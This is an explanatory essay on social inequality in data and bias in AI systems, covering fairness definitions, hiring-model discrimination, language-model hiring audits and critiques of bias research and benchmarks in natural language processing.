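# Social inequality in data and bias in AI systems: what fairness research implies for remedies

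## What do "bias" and "fairness" mean for systems that learn from data?

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system to give some groups of people worse or less accurate results than others, in ways that critics regard as unjust. Scholars of computing, law and philosophy have studied it since the 1990s. It gained wider public attention in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that a program widely used in the United States to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants (Birhane, *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, 2026).

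Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples that programmers supply, instead of following rules they wrote for the task. When the examples describe people, they come from societies where race, sex, age and wealth affect who gets schooling, work and credit, and who draws police attention. The program picks up those patterns along with the useful ones.

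### From old records to a new decision

Suppose a company wants software to rank applicants for a sales job. The company starts with the files of people it hired in earlier years. These files are the training data, meaning the records, texts or images from which a system learns patterns. In the toy example in the introduction to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, each file contains a person's college grades and interview score. Inputs like these are called features.

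The company also has to decide what to predict. It can't measure directly whether someone is "a good employee", so it picks a measurable quantity, called the target variable, to stand in for that idea. The textbook uses the average performance review after two years in the job. If a past employee averaged 3.8 out of 5, then 3.8 is the label for that example, the recorded value of the target variable. Using the number of sales closed instead would produce a different system. Neither choice is neutral, since reviews reflect whatever prejudices the managers hold and sales depend partly on the prejudices of customers.

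Next comes training. In the simplest case the company looks for a formula of this form:

predicted review = a + (b × grades) + (c × interview score)

Training means finding the values of a, b and c that bring the predictions as close as possible to the labels. The usual method, linear regression, minimises the sum of the squared differences between predictions and labels. The formula with these values is the model. The company enters each new applicant's grades and interview score to get a predicted review. It then ranks the applicants by predicted review and picks those above a cutoff, which depends on how many posts it has to fill.

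The formula has no term for sex or race, but in the textbook's example one of the two groups still clears the cutoff less often. Its members received lower reviews on average in the past, and grades correlate with group membership. This makes grades a proxy, meaning a feature that is not itself a protected trait but correlates with one, as postcode does with race. Grades also carry real information about the job, so dropping them would make the predictions worse for everybody. We can't tell from the files why the reviews were lower. Managers may have marked the group down, the workplace may have held its members back, or unequal schools may have put them at a disadvantage years earlier. A learning algorithm has no general way to tell which of these patterns are knowledge and which are prejudice. For example, it can learn from data both that smoking is associated with cancer and that girls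 like pink, but it takes a social judgement to call the second pattern a stereotype.

The training data also lack labels for rejected applicants, because the company never reviewed their job performance. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe the same problem, called selective labels, in lending, where a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the company has misjudged a whole class of applicants for years, its own records will not show the mistake.

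Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, don't need a table of past employees to make a hiring decision. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. Post-training then shapes how the model responds, for example by using sample answers for it to imitate or human ratings of its own answers. An employer can then paste in a job advert and two CVs and ask which person to interview.

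Either stage can add a bias, so the biases a language model shows may not all come from web text. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten language models before and after post-training. They gave every model a vacancy and two invented applicants, varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age, and counted how often the model chose that applicant. The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. In one family, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, Bone and colleagues traced the change to the step in which the model learns from example answers. The same step brought the largest gain in matching applicants' skills and experience to the job. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the figure may not apply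 to the largest commercial models.

### Three meanings of bias

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" in an older, more neutral sense than the critical one it has in everyday English. It defines bias as deviation from a standard, and points out that the same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another. In the official statistics it cites, women held 7.8% of American jobs in aerospace engineering and 97% of those in speech and language pathology. Both figures are far from women's share of the population. Whether either is morally wrong depends on how it came about and on what the share ought to be, which statistics can't determine.

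Arguments about AI run together at least three standards, and the hiring example can pull them apart.

In statistics, bias is a systematic gap between data or predictions and the facts they are supposed to describe. Suppose a company trains a model to score job applicants using only files from its London office, where managers give generous ratings, and then uses it in Leeds. Every prediction for Leeds is 0.3 points too high. The model is statistically biased, but the ranking of the applicants stays the same and no group is disadvantaged.

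However, errors often fall on one group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a hypothetical employer who judges applicants' reliability by references from their earlier employers. Some of those earlier employers call women unreliable for absences they overlook in men. These labels are false, and prejudice explains why the errors count against women. Lopez (2021), in *Bias does not equal bias*, calls this socio-technical bias to distinguish it from simple measurement error.

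In the second sense, data are biased when they accurately record an unequal society. Suppose women at the company really do close fewer sales because managers give the best territories to men. The sales figures are correct, and so are predictions based on them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that even a perfect measure of who commits crime would reflect objectionable social structures, including the way the law defines crime.

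Lopez's main example is a real system, announced by the Austrian public employment service in 2018, that would sort unemployed people into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. Its designers had fitted a statistical model to case histories from 2015 onwards, and the model gave people recorded as "female" a lower score, all else being equal. Lopez accepts the lower score as a correct, if simplified, picture of a labour market that disadvantages women. She objects to the plan for the lowest group, whom the service meant to pass to outside agencies without full access to its own support. The service could instead have used the same scores to decide where to put most of its help. So an accurate record of inequality need not lead to unjust treatment. Likewise, the sales company could use its predictions to identify who needs a better territory.

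If the company uses them to turn women away, people disagree about whether that is fair. One argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a decision-maker has a moral reason not to extend an earlier injustice into a new domain, although other reasons can outweigh it. The entry also describes the view of the philosopher Eva, who ties fairness to accuracy. Eva argues that a group's average score should track its base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome in question, because it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The entry responds with the example of airport security, where everyone's bag is scanned although passengers differ in the risk they pose, and most people think that is fair. This example seems to defeat the claim that fairness always requires scores to follow real differences, but it does not show when a company may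 ignore those differences.

Unjust treatment, the third meaning, can occur even when the records contain no error or inequality. If the reviews are accurate, men and women do equally well, and the model predicts both correctly, a recruiter who demands a predicted score of 4.2 from women and 3.8 from men still treats the women unjustly, and inspecting the training data would not reveal the cause.

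Language models are a less clear-cut case. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of applicants who were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name, and asked for a yes or no on each applicant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for only the White-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and for only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues count a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. The later models cannot simply be copying what employers did, because the gap has reversed. Post-training is the likely reason, but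 the experiment did not compare models before and after it, and the evidence of a change over time depends on a single earlier model.

### Fairness, harm and the law's two terms

Like "bias", "fairness" has no settled meaning. Some complaints of unfairness are comparative, as when an applicant objects that someone with the same record got an interview and she did not. Others concern only what a person is due. If the software rejects an applicant because it garbled her file, she has a grievance even if it garbles everyone's file equally. Computer scientists have turned the comparative idea into formal criteria, several of which conflict with one another.

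Researchers also classify these harms by type. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of a resource or an opportunity. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), which uses the term "allocative", gives the example of systems that rank men's CVs above those of equally qualified women.

Representational harm means portraying a group unfavourably, demeaning it or leaving it out. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program that translates a Turkish sentence about a doctor or a nurse into English has to supply a gender. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that the share of women in the occupation and a general tendency to default to "he" almost perfectly predict which pronoun the program produces. The harm comes from repeating the stereotype to everyone who uses the service, not from anyone losing a job over a single translation. This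 makes it harder to count than a rejected application, and the technical literature has given it less attention.

American employment law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, equated it with intentional discrimination in guidance on hiring algorithms. Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face disproportionately excludes a protected group. According to the EEOC, an employer is liable for disparate impact unless it shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

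### What would count as repairing the data

The slogan "bias in, bias out" suggests that if data reflect inequality, repairing the data should remove the bias. Birhane lists this slogan among the field's persistent myths. The dispute is hard to follow unless it is clear which remedies count as repairs to the data.

A data-only remedy changes the data a system learns from but leaves its task, training method and use as they were. Correcting a label that a clerk typed as 3.2 when the manager had written 3.8 is a data-only remedy, and so is adding files on a group that the company has rarely hired. Choosing a different target variable changes the task, so it is not a data-only remedy. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) describe a university that predicts "student success", measured by first-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, switching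 to second-year grades could treat them better. The switch would change what the university predicts without correcting any data, since the old grades were all accurate. Penalizing unequal predictions during training changes the method. Setting a lower cutoff for one group changes the use, as does using the scores for mentoring instead of selection.

The boundary between data-only remedies and other remedies depends on how carefully someone has defined the target variable. Suppose a manager gives women lower marks than their work deserves. If the target is the quality of the work, those marks are false labels, and correcting them is a data-only remedy. If the target is the manager's mark, the labels are accurate, and the problem is the choice to predict them. Companies seldom write down which they mean. For language models, the boundary falls within post-training, where replacing some of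 the example answers in an existing stage changes only the data, but adding a new stage changes the method.

What a remedy could achieve depends heavily on the kind of bias. Lopez thinks better data, a better target variable or a better model can in principle repair measurement faults, including those rooted in prejudice. When the data accurately record inequality, she thinks repair is the wrong aim. The Austrian model predicts well because it separates people by sex, age and nationality. She argues that removing those entries or balancing the data would wreck the model, so its use has to change instead.

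Danks and London see more scope for remedies that change the data. They suggest that developers of a system for allocating health care might deliberately train it on figures that reflect the society they want, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. The sales company could do the same by raising the recorded sales of women who had poor territories to what they would have sold with good ones. That is a data-only remedy by the definition above, although it makes the records less accurate about past sales. The model would then predict how applicants would do in a company that assigns territories fairly. Until the managers change how they assign them, some of the women the company hires will sell less than the model predicted.

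## How can a system discriminate without anyone intending it?

The standard account of this problem is Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), an essay on American employment law. They argue that an employer who uses data mining, the search for useful patterns in large sets of records, can shut out people from protected groups even when acting in good faith. Because nobody chose that result, its source is hard to find and to explain to a court.

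They took the argument to the EEOC in 2015 in their joint *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. They follow a data-mining project from the definition of the problem to the finished model and identify four places where discrimination can enter unnoticed, as well as a fifth possibility, that someone introduces it deliberately. Better data can repair only some of these faults.

### Choosing what to predict

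A hiring model needs a target variable to represent "a good employee". Barocas and Selbst point out that reasonable definitions of "good" may differ in how much of a protected group they exclude.

Suppose the sales company from the previous section worries about staff turnover and uses a model to predict whether an applicant will stay for two years. Parents of small children leave sooner because the company's hours don't suit them. The model gives them lower scores, including those who outsell everyone else while they are there. If the company predicted monthly sales instead, some of these parents would rank near the top.

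Better data can't repair a badly chosen target variable. If the company's system predicts who will stay, a more complete record of who stayed won't fix the problem. The company has to change what the system predicts, and it may then need new training data. In a well-known case studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, an American health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Barocas and Selbst advise employers to estimate how each possible definition of the target would affect protected groups before choosing one. Employers can try several definitions because there are many sound ways to choose staff.

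### Learning from tainted labels

A learning algorithm treats its training labels as correct. Barocas and Selbst warn that if an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions may learn to reject such graduates too.

In an invented example, a company has records of 1,000 past applicants, 500 men (group A) and 500 women (group B). Half of each group, 250 people, could do the job well. The managers who assessed them rated all 250 capable men as good, but only 150 of the capable women. They marked down the other 100 because those women had gone to women's colleges. No incapable applicant was rated as good.

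The company trains a model on these records. The model can match every label with a simple rule: accept anyone with the right skills, unless the CV lists a women's college.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Capable | 250 | 250 |
| Recorded as good | 250 | 150 |
| Accepted by the model | 250 | 150 |
| Capable but rejected | 0 | 100 |

The company checks the model the way developers normally do, by setting aside some of the records before training and comparing the model's predictions with their labels. Every prediction matches, so the measured accuracy is 100%. But the model is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 applicants, all of them capable women. It rejects 40% of the capable Bs and none of the capable As. The check doesn't reveal these errors because the labels contain the same 100 mistakes.

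The company might respond by collecting records of another 500 women (Bs), assessed by the same managers in the same way. Of the 1,000 Bs it now has, 500 are capable but only 300 have a good mark, so the recorded rate is still 30%, against a true base rate of 50%. The model also has twice as many examples of women's-college graduates whom the managers turned down. Extra records reduce random error, but they don't correct the managers' consistent underrating of women.

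Correct labels would solve the problem completely. A data-only remedy can supply them in principle, since the company could ask new assessors to judge the same applicants on a sample of work, with the college hidden. But old records often can't be repaired this way, and Barocas and Selbst write that there is frequently "no obvious method" for removing the taint. According to Barocas's lecture slides, *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, the company would need to know what assessment a fair manager would have given. It might also need to know how each person would have performed in a workplace that did not discriminate, which no file contains. If colleagues are hostile to a group, its members may really perform worse, so even a scrupulous reviewer will record a poor result and there will be no false label to correct.

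Under some conditions, changing the training method can make up for labels that nobody can correct. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a model in which each capable member of group B has the same fixed chance of wrongly getting a bad label. Suppose the managers marked down 150 of the 250 capable Bs at random rather than by college. Nothing on a CV now separates those 150 from the other 100. A model that can tell the groups apart and only tries to match the records will reject all 250, because that contradicts 100 labels, while accepting them would contradict 150.

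Blum and Stangl then add a requirement called equal opportunity, which means the model must accept the same share of people recorded as good from each group. It can no longer accept the capable As and reject the capable Bs. Accepting both contradicts 150 labels, while rejecting both contradicts 350, so the model accepts all 500 capable people, which is the correct rule despite the wrong records. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends this result to a wider range of data and models.

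This method fails in the women's-college case because the model already accepts everyone recorded as good, in both groups. It therefore meets the equal-opportunity requirement while still rejecting 100 capable women. Whether the method works depends on what kind of mistakes the managers made, and the company can't tell that from the records.

Something close to the invented example happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first sorting of applicants, which the school hoped would save work and make selection more consistent. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, report that Franglen studied how the selection panel made its choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection. It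 lowered the scores of women and of people from racial minorities, whom it identified by surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or origin.

Franglen judged his work by how closely it agreed with the panel, so the closer the agreement, the more of the panel's prejudice he copied. The case is not a pure example of unintended discrimination, though, because somebody had to write the step that guessed at ethnicity. A modern learning algorithm could have found the same pattern without such a step.

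### Missing people and missing details

Records can also mislead even when every label is correct. An employer that has rarely hired from a group has few examples of people from that group who succeeded. Barocas and Selbst give the example of older employees who excel at a job but have different credentials from the younger majority.

Suppose 950 of a company's 1,000 sales staff are under 40. The best sellers among them tend to have marketing degrees, while the best sellers among the 50 older staff tend to have long experience in shops. A model that fits one formula to everybody will give most of the weight to the degree, because errors on 50 people add little to its total error. It will underrate older applicants with long experience in shops.

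Collecting more data helps most in this case. With accurate records of several hundred more older staff, and a formula flexible enough to treat shop experience differently by age, the model can learn both patterns. But the records are hard to get. The company has no performance reviews for people it turned away, so it has to hire some of them or find another employer willing to share its records. Barocas and Selbst add that some groups leave fewer digital traces because they have had less access to the technology that produces them.

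Other models fail because their features are too coarse, even when no manager is prejudiced and the sample isn't skewed. Many employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may be a poor predictor of skill. Members of some protected groups are less likely to attend famous universities. If 30 of every 100 applicants from lesser-known universities are capable, and the university is the model's only input, it gives all 100 the same 30% chance. The 30 capable applicants lose out, and members of disadvantaged groups are overrepresented among them. Barocas calls this "unintentional redlining", after the practice of refusing service to whole neighbourhoods.

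Adding more applicants described in the same coarse way wouldn't help. In principle, the company could fix the fault by collecting more detail about each applicant, such as the results of a test of the actual work. Barocas and Selbst report that some firms had already used new public sources of data to find skilled people without the usual credentials, and that these tools had made employers' workforces more diverse. But a work test costs more than reading a degree from a CV. Collecting more data can't settle whether the saving justifies judging some groups less accurately, because that is a question about fairness.

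### Proxies and masking

Evolv, a company that sold hiring software, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors that an employee would soon quit. Because American cities are racially segregated, that distance can be a close proxy for race. According to Barocas and Selbst, Evolv knew this and dropped the predictor, while other companies kept using it for the same purpose.

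They see no obvious rule for how strongly a feature must correlate with race before an employer should worry, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it. Better data would not solve the problem, since the distances and their link to quitting are already correct. Adding features may make it worse, because several that look harmless can together identify a group. In his 2014 Jotwell review of the essay, James Grimmelmann jokes that birth year, car colour and favourite brand of potato chip might together reveal national origin.

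This is also why deleting the protected trait achieves so little. Hanneke and Clifton (2023), in *Ethics Issues in Data Mining*, describe a CV-screening tool that favoured men after its developers trained it on earlier applications. The developers stopped it from using the obviously gendered words, then scrapped it because they feared other biases remained.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a later article in the *California Law Review*, goes further and questions whether race can be separated from its proxies at all. It argues that race and features such as residence, language and birthplace help constitute each other. If so, an engineer who tries to remove every trace of race from a file has no clear place to stop.

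A prejudiced employer can also use proxies to hide deliberate discrimination. The employer could search the data for a feature that reliably picks out a group, then present it as a neutral hiring criterion. Barocas and Selbst call this masking. Better data won't stop it, because the employer wants the result. They still consider masking less dangerous than unintentional discrimination. Discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer has little reason to disguise it so elaborately, while many honest employers can discriminate without noticing.

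Grimmelmann describes a case between intentional and unintentional discrimination. A data broker deliberately marks down tenants from Black neighbourhoods, and an employer who doesn't know this buys the list and feeds it into a hiring model. Race then affects the hiring decisions, but almost nobody could reconstruct how.

### "Not good enough" and "too good"

Barocas and Selbst divide the resulting models into two kinds. Some are "not good enough" because tainted labels, sampling gaps or coarse features have made them less accurate than they could be. Others are "too good". They predict correctly, but members of a protected group lose out because the qualities the employer wants really are unevenly distributed. The model that uses distance from work is an example of the second kind. If its developers make it more accurate, it will follow the pattern of segregated housing more closely. Such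 models are also harder to challenge under employment law, since an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts performance.

The division is sound, but a company can't apply it from its own test results. The model that rejects women's-college graduates scores 100%, so it appears to be too good. Only someone who knows that the 100 women are capable can see that the model is not good enough. The hostile workplace doesn't fit neatly into either kind, because the model is accurate but the employer caused the difference the model measures.

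Barocas and Selbst therefore call for "well considered use of data mining, not its abandonment", and they want the EEOC to develop the expertise to guide employers. They expect many companies to fix faulty models out of self-interest, since a company that misjudges good applicants loses good staff. But they don't expect self-interest to be enough when a fix costs more than it brings in.

Their last recommendation is to change the job rather than the model, through more training, family-friendly arrangements and a workplace that welcomes people it used to exclude. Data mining treats a person's future performance as unrelated to working conditions, but the employer controls many of those conditions. If the sales company changed its hours, more parents would stay, and having small children would no longer predict that someone will quit. Adding to the old records could not achieve this, because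 they describe the job as it was.

### Would human judgement do better?

An employer who stops using a hiring model has to rely on managers' judgment again, and that may be worse. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the best case for this argument. People who discriminate may lie about it, and many don't know their own reasons. An investigator can run a model twice on the same applicant, changing only her sex, but a manager asked to judge her again would remember the first time. The investigator can also check what the developers told the model to predict and which data they used, and so work out how much of a gap between groups comes from each choice and how much comes from inequality outside the company.

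Kleinberg and colleagues also describe a correction that few managers could make. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than their work deserves. Only a model that is given students' race can learn that these students get better college grades than their letters suggested, and adjust for the difference. The adjustment requires one trustworthy measure, in this case the grades, and the company with the prejudiced managers has none.

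Experiments leave little doubt that human employers discriminate. In the early 2000s, as Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with typically White names got 50% more calls than equivalent ones with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, later sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. (The 1.6 points in the previous section is the gap once researchers compare applications within the same employer and occupation.)

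Some language models now do better than that on the same kind of test. Gao and colleagues, whose results on race appear in the previous section, also compared men with women. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, showed no significant gap on either race or sex. So a company could pick a model that treats names more evenly than the average large employer does, or one whose bias is larger than the employer's and in the other direction.

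An average gap between groups doesn't show whether the same applicant would be rejected everywhere. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied widely between companies, so a person whom one employer rejects out of prejudice has a fair chance with another. Bone and colleagues tested whether that would still hold if employers used language models. They counted an applicant as excluded when at least nine of their ten models chose the rival more than half the time. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Most of the rise came from the models agreeing more about who was better qualified, which is what employers want, but the models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones. The experiment shows that checking models one at a time would miss part of the harm, though it had no human recruiters for comparison and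 so can't show that people would have excluded fewer applicants.

Putting a person in charge of the final decision does not help much either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs using recommendations from a simulated AI that favored some races over others. The participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

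The claim that models are easier to inspect holds up better, and St George's supports it. The school's intake looked better than that of most of its rivals, with 12% of students having non-European names, against 5% at Westminster. Yet investigators could prove discrimination at St George's because its rule was written down in a program. The program had copied the panel, so returning to the panel would not have removed the bias. Franglen replied, "It used to be worse," when one of the two lecturers who exposed the program confronted him, according to *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020).

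Yet the program had done all the initial selection for about four years before Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported it in December 1986. Lowry and Macpherson write that many staff didn't know what it contained, and that those who did kept quiet. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that a program's existence isn't enough to make inspection possible. They want the law to make developers store every component of a model, including its training data, and they warn that without such rules discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Barocas and Selbst point out that many employers also buy ready-made software, which they can't examine or improve themselves.

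With the records that Kleinberg and colleagues ask for, an investigator could quickly find the fault in the invented company. If the investigator deleted the women's colleges from the CVs and ran the model again, it would accept 100 women it had rejected. Questioning the managers might never reveal the rule. But to prove that the rule was wrong, the investigator would still need evidence from outside the company's files that those women could do the job.

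## What is missing from research on bias in language technology?

The harm in the hiring examples is clear, because a capable applicant misses an interview. Harm is often harder to identify in natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with software that processes language. If a program scores one way of writing as ruder than another, a researcher still has to explain who is worse off and why. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in NLP in *Language (Technology) is Power* and found that researchers often had not explained this.

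### What the 146 papers measured

Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research, for papers from before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness". They kept the papers on social bias and dropped those that used the words in another sense, such as media bias. Then they followed citations in both directions to find papers without the keywords. They left out research on speech. The largest group, 54 papers, dealt with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists.

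They sorted each paper twice, first by the harm its authors gave as a motive and then by the harm its technique measured or was meant to reduce. A paper could fall into several categories.

| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
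| Vague or no motive | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The mismatch is widest for allocational harm. Thirty papers cited it as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many researchers speculated instead. For example, they might show that an embedding places names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words. They would then warn that a CV-screening program built on it would reject Black applicants, which may be true, but nobody had tested such a program.

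Blodgett and colleagues found no apparent normative concern in 32% of the papers, meaning no claim that the system's behaviour was wrong as well as inaccurate. Saunders and Byrne, for instance, objected that an excess of some gendered forms in the training data led to translation errors. Reducing errors is worthwhile, but counting them doesn't show which ones hurt someone.

Researchers also used "racial bias" to mean different things. Some meant the position of names in an embedding, some meant sentiment scores that changed with the name in a sentence, and others meant high toxicity scores for tweets in a Black dialect. Removing names from the training data might help with the first two, which concern text about Black people, but do nothing for the third, which concerns text written by them.

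Nearly all the papers looked for bias in a system's predictions, and many also looked in datasets. Few examined how developers had defined the task, instructed the people who label the data, or chosen the measure of success. Cao and Daumé, an exception, studied programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and showed how these programs reproduce the assumption that everyone is either a "he" or a "she". More data wouldn't fix such faults, just as it wouldn't fix a badly chosen target variable, and researchers who look only at data and outputs are likely to miss them.

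### Three recommendations

Blodgett and colleagues first ask researchers to draw on work outside NLP about language and social hierarchy, and to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. Researchers could then explain why a stereotype matters without having to imagine its effect on a hiring program. Second, they ask researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why, including the values behind that judgement.

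In their third and more radical recommendation, they ask researchers to start from the experience of the people a system affects and to rethink who holds power over its design. They argue that collecting a new dataset or training a better model assumes the system should exist and leaves every decision with its developers.

One question underlies all three: "How are social hierarchies, language ideologies, and NLP systems coproduced?" Language ideologies are beliefs about which ways of speaking are correct, educated or rude. "Coproduced" means that hierarchies, ideologies and systems help create one another. Suppose people look down on a group and therefore regard its dialect as bad English. Developers who share that belief train a program on edited standard English, and it fails on the dialect. Engineers then describe the dialect as "noisy text" and convert it to the standard form, a step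 they call normalization. Speakers who want the software to work change how they write, which makes the standard form look even more like the only proper English.

Blodgett and colleagues offer this as a set of research questions and don't measure how strong each link is. The link from beliefs to software is easy to document, but it is much harder to show that software changes what people believe about a dialect.

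### African American English

The case study is African American English, a variety of English that millions of people speak, most of them Black Americans. It has consistent grammatical rules. For example, speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "bestfrienddd mad at me", and can use "be" for something that happens repeatedly.

Many language programs handle African American English badly. In *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English*, Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2018) tested parsers on 250 tweets in each variety. Parsers work out the grammar of a sentence, such as which word is the subject of which verb. A parser trained on standard English correctly linked and labelled 43.0% of the words in the African American English tweets and 57.0% in the mainstream ones.

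They then gave the parser embeddings learned from 60.8 million tweets, along with artificial training sentences, some made by altering standard English by rule, for example by deleting an "is". Accuracy rose for both groups, to 50.7% and 66.2%, but the gap between them grew from 14.0 to 15.5 points. The gap also grew when they used a word-tagging program designed for Twitter, from 5.9 to 8.2 points. With a second type of parser, it shrank slightly. They left open whether a smaller gap is better than higher accuracy for everyone, since the answer depends on what the parser is for.

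Programs that score posts for toxicity do more direct damage, because platforms can use the scores to remove posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by online workers. The classifier flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users.

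An ordinary accuracy check would have hidden this. The classifier agreed with the workers' labels on 94.3% of the African American English tweets and only 87.5% of the others, so it appeared to serve speakers of the dialect better. Its accuracy on the dialect tweets was that high only because the workers had labelled almost nine in ten of them offensive. The collection was unusual because its creators had searched for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech database. But on a separate, much larger set of tweets, the classifier was still about twice as likely to label African American English tweets offensive.

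Sap and colleagues next tested whether information about dialect or race changed workers' labels. They asked new workers about 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text. A second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a sign of the author's race, and a third had to consider the author's likely race directly. Workers who saw only the text rated African American English tweets as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group. Information about dialect did not significantly change how often workers said a tweet offended them personally, but the prompt about race did.

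Relabelling tweets in this way is a data-only remedy, and it seems to help. But the experiment can't show which labels are right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Later work by Sap and others, described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. So both the choice of annotators and the instructions they receive matter.

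The problem persists in current language models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models pairs of texts with the same content in the two varieties. Eighteen models were more likely to call the African American English version toxic, and all 19 were less likely to call it professional. The toxicity test used only 20 pairs, which Törnberg wrote himself, but the models came from nine organisations and almost all erred in the same direction. Researchers increasingly use such models to label data, so these judgements can end up in the training data of later systems.

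### Why a performance gap doesn't fully describe the wrong

Suppose a parser did just as badly on legal contracts as on African American English. Few people would call this unjust to lawyers. Blodgett and colleagues attribute the difference between the two cases to the dialect's history. Americans have long treated it as broken English, and its speakers suffer as a result at school, when they look for housing, and in court, where listeners misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. A toxicity filter that flags their tweets adds to this treatment. It can remove their posts, make the dialect seem offensive to other people, and push speakers to write differently.

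Describing missing data as a gap leaves out the decisions that produced it. Blodgett and colleagues repeat a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for several varieties of English, including Australian and Singaporean. When he asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". The data were missing because of that decision about whom to serve.

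Closing the performance gap between groups might even do harm. Blodgett and colleagues ask whether language systems give more power to institutions that already mistreat a community, for example through surveillance. Black users might prefer a parser that worked badly on their posts if the police were using it to monitor them.

### Norwegian salmon

After naming a harm, a researcher still has to measure it. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines four bias benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items for scoring how biased a model is. In two of them, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, each item pairs a stereotyped sentence with an alternative. The score is the share of items in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and the ideal score is 50%.

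The title comes from a StereoSet item meant to test for a racial stereotype. The item begins with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon, in which "Norwegian" is misspelled. The model must then choose between a sentence about an exchange student who stars in art shows and plays and one about an exchange student who stars in the football team. The first sentence is about a fish, Norwegian is a nationality rather than a race, and neither continuation expresses a recognisable stereotype about Norwegians.

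Other items have less obvious faults. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a bet on a Scottish horse with a bet on an American one. Another describes Vince as either "poor" or "rich", "so he had very little money". Any competent model should prefer "poor", because the alternative contradicts itself, but the benchmark counts that choice as evidence of bias. A StereoSet item contrasts a caring mother with a mean one. It can't detect the harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, because it never mentions fathers.

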